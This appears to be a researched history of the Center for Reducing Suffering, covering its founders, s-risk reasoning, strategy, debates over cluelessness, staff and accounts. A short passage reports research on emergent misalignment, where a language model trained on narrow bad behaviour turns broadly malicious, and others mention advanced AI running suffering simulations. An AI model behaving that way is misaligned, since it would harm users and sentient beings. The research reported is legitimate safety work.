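# The Center for Reducing Suffering: its founding by Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding and its history since 2020

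## Where did the Center for Reducing Suffering come from?

Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a small non-profit research group, in 2020. It studies how to reduce the most intense suffering of all sentient beings, human or not, and above all how to prevent futures with suffering on a vast scale.

### The ideas behind it

CRS grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. The moral psychologist Lucius Caviola writes in *Effective Altruism* that the movement asks how to do the most good with limited resources. Many people in EA accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. If humanity survives, and particularly if it settles space, most of the beings who will ever live don't exist yet, so even a small change in how their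 lives go could matter enormously.

CRS accepts that reasoning and combines it with suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum (the movement's main online discussion site), Baumann (2020) wrote that many of these views recognise other values too, and that some do not judge acts by their consequences alone. He was objecting to how outsiders often equate the whole family with negative utilitarianism, the view that one should minimise total suffering.

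Participants in the same session also discussed the more extreme forms of such views. Sebastian Schwiecker recalled a Facebook poll in which both founders had answered that no amount of happiness could make up for one day of drowning in lava, an answer he found extremely strange. Baumann replied that the poll had asked about a trade he would make for himself, and that he would probably have answered differently about a single minute. He added that people can share CRS's priorities without so strict a view, since a high but finite weight on suffering can be enough. Jonas Vollmer, who had helped to build the German-speaking branch of EA, objected that some of these views imply that most happy people would be better off dead than running a small risk of severe suffering later. Baumann agreed that some do but denied that all of them do. One can, for instance, value happiness and hold that a life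 above some threshold of welfare is acceptable even if it contains some severe suffering.

CRS most wants to prevent s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. Baumann (2017) gave simulations as an example in *S-risk FAQ*. Computers may one day run simulations so detailed that the individuals inside them are sentient. An advanced AI might then run huge numbers of them, say to learn human psychology or to predict what people would do in a conflict. If the simulated people can suffer, the total could exceed anything in history, even if no one wanted it. This example assumes that artificial minds can feel, which is unsettled. Other s-risks don't depend on that assumption. For example, settlers who spread wild animals to other planets would also spread the animals' hunger and disease.

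In the version of the FAQ on CRS's website, s-risks are now defined relative to expected future suffering instead of past suffering on Earth. This is a stricter test, because in a civilisation spread over many planets, even a tiny proportion of miserable lives could involve more suffering than all of Earth's past. Baumann acknowledged in 2020 that a single threshold obscures differences in severity between s-risks, which can span many orders of magnitude. He saw no clear way to fix the definition and thought that "preventing worst-case outcomes" might convey the idea better.

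Whether a person should prioritize s-risks depends on their values and their forecasts. Baumann separated the two with a pair of ratios he took from David Althaus, a researcher in the same circle. The N-ratio is the weight a person gives to suffering relative to happiness. The E-ratio is the amount of happiness they expect in the future per unit of suffering. On this simple accounting, the future is bad on balance when N is larger than E. Someone who expects ten times as much happiness as suffering (E = 10) but gives suffering a hundred times the weight (N = 100) will still think the future is bad on balance.

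Baumann guessed that differences in values explain more of the disagreement among longtermists than differences in forecasts do. He thought that someone who shared his factual beliefs but held the values of Will MacAskill, a leading longtermist philosopher, would probably not consider s-risks a top priority, though they would still see them as deserving some concern. The case for CRS's priorities therefore depends heavily on an ethical judgement, which someone could reject while agreeing with Baumann about what the future is likely to hold.

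### From Tomasik's essays to the Center on Long-Term Risk

The suffering-focused part of EA formed largely around the essays of Brian Tomasik, an American who later worked as a programmer at Microsoft. He tells the story in *History of This Website*, on his site Essays on Reducing Suffering. In June 2006, aged 19, he wrote to David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, and Pearce soon reserved a web domain for him. Tomasik had been an ordinary utilitarian who thought it important to create new happiness, but during 2006 he came to believe that happiness could not compare with how awful experiences like torture are. Two years later he replaced "Utilitarianism" in the site's title with "Reducing Suffering", partly because his views had changed and partly because almost everyone supports reducing suffering, while many people dislike utilitarianism.

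Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) set out much of what later worried people about s-risks. He argued that space colonisation would more likely increase total suffering than decrease it. Because many others care a great deal about colonising space, he proposed a bargain instead of concluding that people like him should try to stop it. They could colonise space and, in return, would accept stronger safeguards against future suffering.

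According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Tomasik opened a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to name a new organisation that would research future suffering, and the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) dates from that month. He left Microsoft in October to concentrate on research. An older team page of the Center on Long-Term Risk, as FRI is now called, credits Vollmer and Caviola as founders alongside him.

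Both names are connected to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity that Caviola co-founded and that says it created FRI. Between 2012 and 2018, EAF built up the effective altruism movement in Germany, Switzerland and Austria through student groups, conferences and press work. It also started Sentience Politics, a think tank for non-human animals, and a research project on the suffering of wild animals. FRI was at first one of its smaller projects. The accounts of EAF and its two predecessor associations show spending of 72,261 Swiss francs on FRI in 2015, or 6.5 per cent of the total. Tomasik recalls raising the institute's entire budget for that year himself. In 2016 EAF received 877,918 francs in unrestricted donations and gave half to FRI, more than to any other project.

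That September Althaus and Lukas Gloor published the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which Baumann's FAQ cites for the definition of s-risks. They argued that discussions of the future tend to focus on either extinction or utopia, leaving out futures where intelligent life survives and spreads suffering through space. Max Daniel, also of FRI, gave a talk on s-risks at an EA conference in Boston in June 2017. In the notes for that talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), he called reducing these risks his institute's main focus.

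Over the next three years the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) dropped most of its other work and reorganised itself around s-risks. *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020* described a move from Berlin to London and a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems. After criticism from other longtermists, EAF had turned from public moral advocacy towards research and had drawn up guidelines that encouraged authors to write about pessimistic views of the future with more nuance. It hoped the guidelines would, among other things, make large funders more interested in s-risks. Open Philanthropy, the biggest grantmaker in EA, had just awarded it $1 million over two years. In the comments under the plans, a defender of the guidelines responded to the worry that they asked people to water down suffering-focused views by arguing that balanced arguments would win more people over.

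FRI renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) on 6 March 2020 (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). Its staff had come to find the old name confusing and grandiose, and British law restricts the use of the word "institute". They left "suffering" out of the new name because they believed academics associate the word with direct charity or activism on present-day causes. Baumann and Vinding included the word in their own organisation's name the same year.

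### Tobias Baumann

Baumann studied mathematics, computer science and physics at Ulm University in Germany, graduating in 2016. According to his *About Me*, he then worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital, and later on cooperative AI at University College London. That field studies how artificial learners can come to cooperate in social dilemmas, where each party gains by acting selfishly but all would do better by cooperating.

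Baumann became interested in suffering through the circle around EAF. He recalled that he encountered the arguments for suffering-focused ethics "from the start" because he was involved with German-speaking effective altruists, and that they appealed to him intuitively, though he could not point to one decisive argument. He named Tomasik, the philosopher Simon Knutsson and Vinding among the writers who had influenced him. By his own account, he was in close contact with FRI in 2017 but was neither employed nor paid by it. In February 2018, FRI published a piece he wrote on "surrogate goals", a proposal to give an AI an extra goal of no real importance, so that anyone who wants to threaten the AI will target that goal instead of something that matters.

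Meanwhile, Baumann was developing a general account of s-risks on his own website. His 2017 FAQ introduced the concept and answered common objections. His typology distinguished incidental s-risks, where suffering is a by-product of some other aim, from agential ones, where someone intends the harm, and natural ones, such as wild animal suffering.

The most useful of these early pieces may be *Risk factors for s-risks* (Baumann, 2019). Because it is hard to describe how an s-risk would come about without relying on a series of guesses, Baumann looked for conditions that would make such outcomes more likely or more severe, however they arose. He took the idea from disaster prevention. Bad government, for example, increases the damage from an earthquake by hampering the rescue, even though it does not cause the earthquake.

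An arms race in AI is one example. If two powers are competing to build the stronger system, neither can pause over safety measures, or over whether its software can suffer, without letting the other pull ahead. The race itself hurts nobody, but it removes precautions that might have prevented a catastrophe, and it could escalate into open conflict. Baumann's full essay, which is also on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog as *Risk factors for s-risks*, groups this pressure with ignorance of the danger and indifference to it under a broader factor, the lack of efforts to prevent s-risks. The other three factors are advanced technology, above all the ability to settle space; weak security and law enforcement; and a deep division of values between powerful groups.

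Baumann thought that strong defences might be a greater worry for s-risks than the weapons strategists usually fear, those that favour the attacker, since nobody could deter a ruler with an impregnable territory from atrocities inside it. He also guessed that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society can often make up for a single failing. Where technology is powerful and few people care about suffering, for example, a fair political compromise might still secure easy improvements, such as better stunning, which spares animals some pain at slaughter. If the guess is right, removing one factor helps most where the other three are present. Baumann did not estimate the probability of any of the factors.

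The approach also broadened Baumann's work to include ordinary political questions, since arms races and polarisation are problems for almost everyone. By September 2020 he had written about electoral reform, space governance and the political representation of future generations, and he had begun to doubt whether contrasting s-risks with existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or potential) was always helpful.

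### Magnus Vinding

Vinding was already an author when he co-founded the center. He first studied at Roskilde University in Denmark, where, he writes in *About*, he explored physics, psychology, philosophy, the history of science and geology. He then earned a degree in mathematics at the University of Copenhagen.

An older team page of the Center for Reducing Suffering lists four books that Magnus Vinding published before the founding. *Speciesism: Why It Is Wrong and the Implications of Rejecting It* (2015) is about discrimination based on species, and *You Are Them* (2017) is about personal identity. The other two are *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016) and *Effective Altruism: How Can We Best Help Others?* (2018). His next book, *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, came out in 2020, and the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* entry dates his announcement of it to 31 May.

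CRS took up some of this work more than the rest. The concern with species is reflected in its mission, which covers all sentient beings, and the ethics of the 2020 book became one of its main subjects. The books on intelligence and personal identity had less influence. The newer page, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team*, lists Vinding's works only from 2020 onward. CRS took the s-risk framework from Baumann more or less whole, and the 2017 FAQ is now on its website under his name.

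### The founding in 2020

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *2020 End-of-Year Fundraiser* (2020), the founders reported that in 2020 they had officially set up CRS as an organisation, launched its website and published articles on suffering-focused ethics, s-risks and cause prioritisation (research into which problems to work on first). The sources consulted do not give the month of the founding, but it was almost certainly no later than 6 September 2020, when Baumann opened his session on the EA Forum by introducing himself as co-founder of "a new longtermist research organisation". Vinding also answered some of the questions.

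The founders do not appear to have said why they set up a separate organisation rather than working within CLR. They came closest in the fundraiser, where they claimed that CRS's open-ended research on how best to reduce suffering "fills an important gap", but they did not say who had left the gap. A division of labour with CLR would explain the decision well, though this is an inference. CLR's research agenda concentrated on conflict involving AI, and the Effective Altruism Foundation had listed topics that it considered very important but that did not fit the agenda, including space governance, rights for digital minds and the danger from malevolent people. Baumann had already written about space governance and, with Althaus, about malevolent leaders, and CRS was considering a project on artificial sentience within its first year.

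There is little sign of a quarrel between CRS and CLR. Althaus was at CLR when he and Baumann wrote together, and Tomasik, who had helped found FRI, became an advisor to CRS. When someone asked in the September session where donors worried about s-risks should give, Baumann recommended both organisations and named CLR first.

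## What is CRS trying to do, and does its reasoning hold up?

CRS wants a future with less severe suffering for all sentient beings. Its *Strategic Plan* bases this aim on three values. The suffering focus puts reducing suffering first, with most attention to those who are worst off. Antispeciesism holds that suffering matters equally whoever experiences it, so wild animals count, and possibly invertebrates and artificial beings too. The long-term focus holds that suffering matters equally whenever it occurs. CRS concentrates on beings in the distant future because it expects the vast majority of sentient beings to live then.

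In September 2026, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *About us* described the organisation as a research center focused on the most intense suffering. The November version describes it as a think tank working toward a future with less suffering. Both versions give preventing s-risks as its main priority.

### From the values to s-risks

Someone could hold all three values and still work on factory farming, for example, rather than s-risks. CRS needs further claims about the future to justify focusing on s-risks. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) split the case for this focus into longtermism, a suffering focus and a worst-case focus, and looked for weaknesses in each.

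Longtermism follows from the number of future beings, provided that people today can influence how those beings fare. Baumann saw several reasons to doubt that they can. Later generations can undo most of what we do, and in a large civilisation a vast number of other people will also shape the outcome. This dilution of our influence might exactly cancel out the higher stakes, unless people today are unusually well placed. He thought they could be, because they come before almost everyone else and can influence their successors, who cannot influence them.

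CRS's focus on suffering depends partly on forecasts. Baumann accepted that better technology may let people get what they want without causing suffering, and that few people want to cause harm. But factory farming grew rapidly without anyone wanting animals to suffer, and he thought something similar could happen to artificial minds. Someone who expects such a catastrophe might prioritize preventing it even without suffering-focused values.

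Baumann argued for focusing on worst cases by comparing a future without severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one with an astronomical amount. This table uses invented numbers to show how the reasoning works. One unit is the amount of suffering in the future that resembles today.

| Future | Probability | Suffering | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No severe suffering | 39% | 0 | 0 |
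| About as much as today | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Astronomical suffering | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |

The astronomical future is 60 times less likely than the one resembling today, but it accounts for more than 99 per cent of the expected suffering. If a campaign against factory farming moved one percentage point of probability from the future resembling today to the one without severe suffering, it would prevent 0.01 units of suffering in expectation. Work on s-risks would match that by lowering the probability of the astronomical future by one in a million. However, if the astronomical future were only 30 times as bad as the one resembling today, it would account for a third of the expected suffering.

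A lot therefore depends on how much possible futures differ in the suffering they contain. Baumann examined this in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021). He suggested treating future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value. That gives a lognormal distribution, whose long tail of very bad outcomes grows with a parameter called σ, which Baumann did not estimate. The worst 1 per cent of outcomes contain about 9 per cent of the expected suffering when σ is 1, about 37 per cent when σ is 2, and more than half only when σ is above roughly 2.3.

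He also looked at how people treat other dangers. The deadliest wars account for such a large share of war deaths that it seems plausible to concentrate on preventing them. Police forces, however, spend a lot on the worst crimes but far less than their whole budget. Baumann concluded that people who want to reduce suffering should devote a significant fraction of their resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. He considered further work on s-risks valuable, "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work". This conclusion is much weaker than the table would suggest.

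CRS adds that few people work on s-risks, so an extra person or dollar should achieve more there. Baumann agreed, but argued that the problem is less neglected than it looks if later generations will work on it anyway, though someone may first have to persuade them to care.

### The strategic plan

CRS has three main research areas: suffering-focused ethics, s-risks and cause prioritisation. It is open to others doing this research. It hopes to start a larger project across many academic disciplines and to pass the results to the effective altruism and animal advocacy movements.

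CRS also wants this research to be open-ended. It cites a psychological study in which participants given two competing hypotheses tended to ignore the less plausible one when making predictions, even though they acknowledged that it deserved some weight. People who worry about s-risks could make the same mistake by settling on one vivid scenario. CRS therefore keeps a very broad list of open questions, including population ethics, voting reform and whether extraterrestrial civilisations might cause s-risks. The drawback is that a small group can pursue only a few of them.

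The case for cooperating with people who hold other values follows fairly directly from CRS's focus on worst cases. Escalating conflict could plausibly lead to a terrible future, and almost everyone would like to avoid one, whatever else they want. CRS also warns that careless efforts to reduce suffering could cause more of it than they prevent.

Much of the plan concerns capacity building, which means putting future people in a better position to reduce suffering. The inspiration is patient philanthropy, the practice of investing money now to give away later, when better opportunities may exist. CRS applies the idea to knowledge, professional networks and the culture of a movement. It says the number of supporters would be a misguided measure of success, because a large movement could still be unstable or badly informed.

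In December 2025 CRS updated its theory of change, the account of how its activities are supposed to reduce suffering. It is now an interactive chart in which readers can click on each arrow to see the assumptions and reasoning behind that step, and how confident CRS is in it. This is an improvement because it makes the plan easier to criticise. But the plan still depends on other people acting on CRS's research, and CRS has little control over whether they do.

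### Powerful AI

In both September 2025 and August 2026, CRS said in its plan that it was agnostic about how best to influence transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly. Its reason was uncertainty about "whether, when, and in what form powerful AI systems will emerge". It wanted to avoid focusing too narrowly on particular scenarios, such as a rapid takeover by a single system.

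By 2026, uncertainty about whether powerful AI would emerge was hard to defend. The research organisation GovAI wrote in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the key question was no longer whether AI would transform the world, but what decision-makers could do about it. Progress in AI also makes long delays less plausible, although it does not show when systems powerful enough to determine the long-term future will arrive.

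There is also more evidence about the form AI is taking. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the growing use and abilities of autonomous AI agents among the main developments of the previous year. But CRS's question of whether to expect many capable agents to coexist or one system to eventually dominate the rest remains open.

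Progress in AI also doesn't settle what someone worried about s-risks should aim for. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding objected to the common assumption that the future is good if humans keep control of AI and bad if they lose it, because humans might use their control to inflict or allow suffering on a vast scale. He cited Tomasik's estimate that there is only a 52 per cent chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. So even if CRS stopped doubting that powerful AI is coming, it could still be unsure what to do about it. By November it had made the subject more prominent, listing how advanced AI or space expansion could lead to worst-case outcomes as one of its three main research areas.

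The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has a narrower focus. In its *2025 Plans*, it argued that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks run through AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the AI safety community, and it set out to become a leader in one relevant area of research. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR staff helped discover emergent misalignment and led work on a simple way to prevent it. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious much more generally. CLR is also drafting proposals to AI companies for "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that should leave no party worse off. It shares some of CRS's caution, since it studies how its own interventions could backfire.

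The two approaches are partly complementary, and CRS refers readers to CLR's research agenda for work on conflict between AI systems. But if AI companies settle the most important questions within a few years, CLR's research could reach them in time, while much of the capacity CRS is building would come too late. If the main dangers come from bad politics or indifference to animals, or appear only much later, CRS's broader approach looks better. Faster progress in AI therefore weakens the case for patience, even if CRS is right about everything else.

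### Implausible implications

Vollmer's objection that some suffering-focused views imply most happy people would be better off dead drew further replies in Baumann's 2020 session. One participant pointed out that a happy person's death would hurt their loved ones and stop that person from helping others. Vollmer then imagined a wise and happy hermit alone on an island. He thought the hermit would reasonably want to keep living unless the expected suffering was pretty significant.

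Vinding replied that intuitions about such cases may be unreliable, since evolution has given people a strong preference for staying alive and they have a poor sense of how bad extreme suffering is. He also argued that treating happiness and suffering symmetrically has strange implications. If welfare is all that counts, a person whose expected future welfare is just below zero should painlessly end their life, even if they badly want to live and finish some project. He also mentioned a small survey by Tomasik in which more than 40 per cent of respondents said they would not burn for one minute in exchange for any number of extra happy years. Vinding called this weak evidence, and it doesn't settle the hermit's case, because refusing a certain minute of burning is very different from preferring death to a small risk of it.

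The objection is a good reason to reject the strictest suffering-focused views, but CRS can defend its priorities without them. Baumann noted that longtermism could support a focus on s-risks when combined with the Asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create miserable lives but there is no comparable reason to create happy ones. The Asymmetry need not imply anything about whether the hermit should go on living.

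### Too unlikely or too remote

In 2020, someone asked Baumann for the most likely reason that s-risks might not be worth working on. Setting ethical disagreements aside, he answered that s-risks could be too unlikely, or too far in the future for anyone to affect now. He believed neither, but said he might change his mind. He also mentioned the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought s-risks seemed harder to make progress on than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

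Rozas, in *Review of the book*, reports that Baumann's 2022 book, *Avoiding the Worst*, puts the chance of an s-risk at no less than one in 1,000. Rozas objects that expected-value reasoning leads to fanaticism, because any probability above zero could justify making s-risks the top priority if the outcome were bad enough. That is a serious problem for the general theory, but the case for acting on a one-in-1,000 risk does not depend on tiny probabilities, since people routinely prepare for less likely disasters. The weakness is the estimate itself, which cannot be checked against any record of past s-risks.

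To deal with the problem of remoteness, Baumann suggested trying to improve the state of civilisation one or two centuries from now, in the hope that the benefits last, or saving money until better opportunities arise. He also favoured working on risk factors such as political polarisation and malevolent leaders. This is sensible, but it weakens the argument from neglectedness, because many people already work on reducing political conflict for other reasons.

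### Long-term cluelessness

A more radical objection, long-term cluelessness, came from within the movement to reduce s-risks. It is the claim that we have no idea which actions make the long-term future better or worse. Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of CLR in January 2025 because he was increasingly convinced that he could not tell whether efforts to reduce s-risks would decrease or increase expected suffering. CLR's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton moved part of his time to grantmaking for animal welfare, though he admitted that cluelessness might undermine that work too.

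Anthony DiGiovanni, one of those researchers, sets out the argument most clearly in *Cluelessness* (2026). To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we would need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up every consequence across the cosmos, would rate it higher. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we cannot say which action would be rated higher. DiGiovanni argues that our understanding is this coarse for every pair of actions, partly because there are important possibilities we have never thought of. Nor can we assume that the unknown effects cancel out, since discovering a new consequence can change our expectations about the others.

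Vinding published two answers, on 26 June and 13 August 2025. He doubted that we are completely clueless, but granted it for the sake of argument in both. The June essay, *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, proceeds as follows:

1. Someone can be sure that only consequences matter and still be unsure which consequences to count. They might give 95 per cent of their credence to counting all of them and 5 per cent to counting only those they can realistically assess.
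2. If they are clueless about the total, the view that counts everything recommends nothing.
3. The view that counts only assessable consequences does recommend something, such as relieving suffering nearby.
4. Since nothing opposes that recommendation, they should follow it, however little credence they give to the view behind it.

Vinding supported the narrower view with the principle that "ought implies can", arguing that we can hardly have a duty to steer consequences we cannot foresee.

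One reader objected that the narrower views may contradict one another. A donation to make slaughter less painful has good effects soon, but it might raise meat prices and increase the suffering of wild animals later. Whether to donate could then depend on where we stop counting effects, and any stopping point might be arbitrary. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton and colleagues tried to provide a principled rule for setting aside the effects we are clueless about, and concluded that it favours helping beings in the near term.

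That conclusion is awkward for CRS because Vinding's argument may well justify reducing suffering, as he intended, but it does not justify a focus on s-risks unless we can assess consequences very far ahead. In one of his illustrative models, 99 per cent of the value we can influence falls within the next 700 years.

In the August essay, *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding argued that we can fall back on virtue when consequences give no guidance. For example, a compassionate general whose soldiers are torturing people would order them to stop without first working out the effects over millions of years. Virtue can also favour effectiveness, since saving 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive seems more compassionate than saving ten. DiGiovanni could accept most of this, since he agrees that virtues such as compassion can still guide us. But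 Vinding's example of a virtuous donation is one to a charity with a strong track record of preventing suffering, and such a record is difficult to establish for work on s-risks.

Vinding tried a more direct reply in August 2026 with *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, an essay he entered under a pseudonym in an EA Forum competition. It shared second place among 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). Vinding argued against the rule that we may prefer one action to another only if every reasonable set of probabilities supports it, because a single outlier can block the preference. He proposed measuring how strongly the estimates favour one action over the other. One version takes the difference between the midpoints of the two actions' ranges of estimates and divides it by half their combined width.

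Suppose, using invented numbers, that estimates of a research project's value run from −90 to 110, while doing nothing is worth exactly 0. The strict rule gives no preference, but Vinding's formula gives 10 divided by 100, or 0.1, in favour of the research. He suggested that such a measure might support further research and building flexible resources, which is close to what CRS already does.

Clifton and DiGiovanni were two of the three judges, and the entries did not significantly change the panel's views. Clifton liked the idea of graded preferences but doubted that anyone could use it, because the ends of the ranges are so vague. If the project's estimates ran from −110 to 90 instead, the score would be −0.1 and the advice would reverse.

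## Who has worked at CRS, and who pays for it?

CRS has pursued its broad agenda with a very small staff. In 2020 the two founders did most of the work, and by the end of that year CRS had only just begun to pay its researchers. Its first appeal was for £60,000 (then about $80,000). The founders wanted to hire one or two more people, free up time for writing and research, and keep about a year's costs in reserve.

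### The staff

CRS made its first hires in 2021. According to its *2021 year in review and our plans for 2022* (2022), Teo Ajantaival joined as a researcher and Winston Oswald-Drummond took on operations and outreach. CRS also paid four interns that year. Both hires were still there in late 2022, when CRS published its *Year in Review 2022* (2022), and Tomasik was an advisor by then.

CRS was looking for a communications manager at the end of 2022 and had hired Alistair Webster by August 2023. Simon Knutsson, one of the writers who had influenced Baumann, also joined around this time. He works part-time on particular texts for the website and comments on colleagues' drafts. Oswald-Drummond does not appear in CRS's *Year in Review 2023* (2023), so he probably left during that year.

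Ajantaival had left CRS by late 2025. In a fundraising post on the EA Forum, Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) described Vinding, Baumann and Webster as the "existing trio" and announced four new colleagues: Ada Sevimli, Alistair Stewart, David Veldran and Zoé Roy-Stang. A year earlier, CRS had planned to add one person. The 2025 expansion was by far the largest in its history.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's team page of 31 July 2026 lists three of the four. Stewart, a former British Army officer who has also worked full-time in animal activism, handles fundraising and partnerships. Roy-Stang works on operations and programmes. Veldran, a doctoral student in moral and political philosophy at the University of Pittsburgh, writes short posts for a general audience. Sevimli was no longer on the page, less than a year after CRS had announced her arrival. Webster had become a communications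 and strategy consultant, and Olivier Bertrand, who organises meetups on suffering-focused ethics in France, was an advisor alongside Tomasik.

These hires shifted the staff away from research. In late 2022, three of the four people at CRS were researchers. Of the three newer recruits whose jobs are known, only Veldran mainly writes, and his job is to explain ideas to new readers. This fits the strategic plan, which depends on other people taking up CRS's research. Stewart and Roy-Stang also brought useful contacts, as both had worked with Sentient Futures, a group concerned with how AI will affect animals and digital minds. Many people in that field might be open to CRS's arguments.

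### Vinding's departure

Vinding writes on his website that he decided in 2026 to leave CRS "to pursue independent research", and he links to a post about the decision. His statement gives only the year. On 12 May, CRS announced a question-and-answer session for the launch of his latest book, and its team page still listed him at the end of July. He may therefore have left in the second half of the year, but organisations can be slow to update team pages.

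Vinding's departure leaves CRS short of experienced researchers. The remaining researchers and writers on the July page are Baumann, Knutsson, who is part-time, and Veldran, who is also working on a doctorate. The loss to the wider effort may be smaller, since Vinding still describes himself on the EA Forum as working to reduce extreme suffering for all sentient beings, which he can do outside CRS.

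It is unclear who leads CRS now. CRS gave Baumann and Vinding the same title, "Writer/Research", in its annual reviews for 2022 and 2023, and its July 2026 team page lists no director. Its transparency page doesn't name any board members. Baumann may well be in charge, since he is the remaining founder.

### The accounts

CRS has published financial reports for each year from 2021 to 2024. The table combines their figures with the targets of its end-of-year appeals. A dash marks a figure missing from both the reports and the appeals.

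| Year | Opening balance | Donations | Spending | Carried forward | Appeal target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | – | – | – | £60,000 |
| 2021 | £5,062 | £77,803 | £81,477 | £1,388 | – |
| 2022 | £1,388 | £171,067 | £101,866 | £70,589 | $100,000 |
| 2023, to October | £68,971 | £94,870 | £75,555 | £88,286 | $100,000 |
| 2024, to October | £68,971 | £102,550 | £89,939 | £57,646 | – |
| 2025 | – | – | – | – | $200,000 |

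CRS nearly ran out of money in its second year. It ended 2021 with £1,388, enough for about six days at that year's rate of spending. Donations then more than doubled, and by the end of 2022 CRS had about eight months of spending in reserve. In January 2022, the founders had expected their total funds for the year to be around twice those of 2021, which was a slight underestimate.

Salaries made up about 96 per cent of CRS's spending in both 2021 and 2022. The largest other cost in 2021 was £2,457 in legal fees, while the website cost £873. In the first months of 2024, everything apart from salaries and work tests (paid trial tasks for job applicants) cost less than £900 in total. CRS therefore has little to cut except staff if donations fall.

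The figures for 2023 and 2024 stop in October, before most of the money from an end-of-year appeal would arrive, so they probably understate annual donations. The table therefore doesn't show that support collapsed after 2022. The 2023 row comes from the annual review, and CRS issued a separate financial report for that year in March 2024. The 2024 row may not even cover ten full months, because CRS's *Transparency* archive dates the report it comes from to 19 October.

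The accounts also contain errors. The smallest is a gap of £1,618 between the balance that Center for Reducing Suffering (2023) carried forward from 2022 and the opening balance in the 2023 review. A late correction or a change in exchange rates could explain this gap.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *2024 Financial Report* (2024) has more serious problems. It gives the same total funds as in 2022, £172,454.89, and the same opening balance as in 2023, £68,970.93. That opening balance and the 2024 donations add up to £171,520.50. After spending £89,938.57, CRS should have had £81,581.93 left, but the report gives £57,646.49.

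Someone most likely reused an earlier report and did not replace all the old numbers. If the donations, spending and final balance are correct, CRS must have started 2024 with about £45,000, not £69,000. But it had £88,286 in October 2023 and was spending about £7,600 a month, which would not explain a fall to £45,000 by the new year. The difference of nearly £24,000 would cover more than two months of spending, which matters to donors judging how urgently CRS needs money. Nothing in the figures suggests that money went missing, but they are too unreliable to show how large the reserves were.

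### Paying for a larger team

In late 2025 CRS put its usual budget at around $125,000 a year and expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026. It had $75,000 in reserve and estimated its funding gap at $150,000 or more. These add up to at least $225,000, so CRS was apparently planning for somewhat more than its minimum budget.

A reader of the forum post asked how CRS could support seven people on a budget that would be one person's salary at some organisations. One of the founders replied that many of the seven were part-time, so the team was equivalent to only about five full-time employees. The founder also did not need a regular salary, and CRS paid the others moderately.

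The $125,000 budget mostly paid for a smaller team, before the four recruits arrived. The $200,000 planned for 2026 works out to $40,000 for each of five full-time equivalents, or $50,000 if one of the five is the founder who needs no salary. Average pay would be lower, since some of the money goes on other costs. The 2022 accounts also suggest modest salaries: CRS spent £98,277 on them, less than £25,000 each if split equally among the four people then on staff. CRS does not publish individual salaries or hours, so the real amounts could differ a lot.

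Low pay makes each donation go further, but it also limits who can afford to work at CRS. A founder who can work without a regular salary provides a large subsidy that doesn't show up in the budget. CRS would have to find that money if it ever needed to replace the founder with someone on an ordinary wage.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a target of $200,000 (about £150,000), more than CRS had received in any year in the table except 2022. Half of that would keep key staff and continue the core research and outreach. The full amount would support the equivalent of three full-time people, expand the fellowship programme and in-person outreach, and strengthen operations and research support. CRS did not explain the difference between this figure of three and the five in the founder's reply, though unpaid work might account for part of it.

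CRS took some risk by recruiting the four new people before it asked donors for the money to secure the team. Its reserves would have covered less than five months of the minimum budget for 2026. In July 2026, its transparency page had no financial report for 2025, so the published accounts do not show whether the appeal reached its target. Nothing in them suggests that the later departures were connected with money.

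### Donors and legal status

CRS has said repeatedly that all its money comes from individual donors. It calls them a diverse group, but its annual reports give neither the number of donors nor the size of the largest gift. Those figures would help show how secure its funding is, because an organization with hundreds of small donors is much safer than one that depends on two or three rich supporters. The jump in donations in 2022 could have come from many small donors or from a few rich ones.

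Relying on individual donors has kept CRS small compared with the organisations it grew out of. Open Philanthropy's two-year grant to the Effective Altruism Foundation was worth four times CRS's usual annual budget a year. With that much money, CRS could have paid several more researchers and would have depended less on any one of them.

But dependence on a large funder has drawbacks too. The hope of attracting one had helped to shape the foundation's writing guidelines. Donors who already share CRS's values are less likely to want it to soften them. CRS says donations do not influence its aims and that it keeps the final decision on how to spend them. In the 2025 appeal, it said it was exploring applications for external funding. Such funding could make its income more secure but might make that independence harder to keep.

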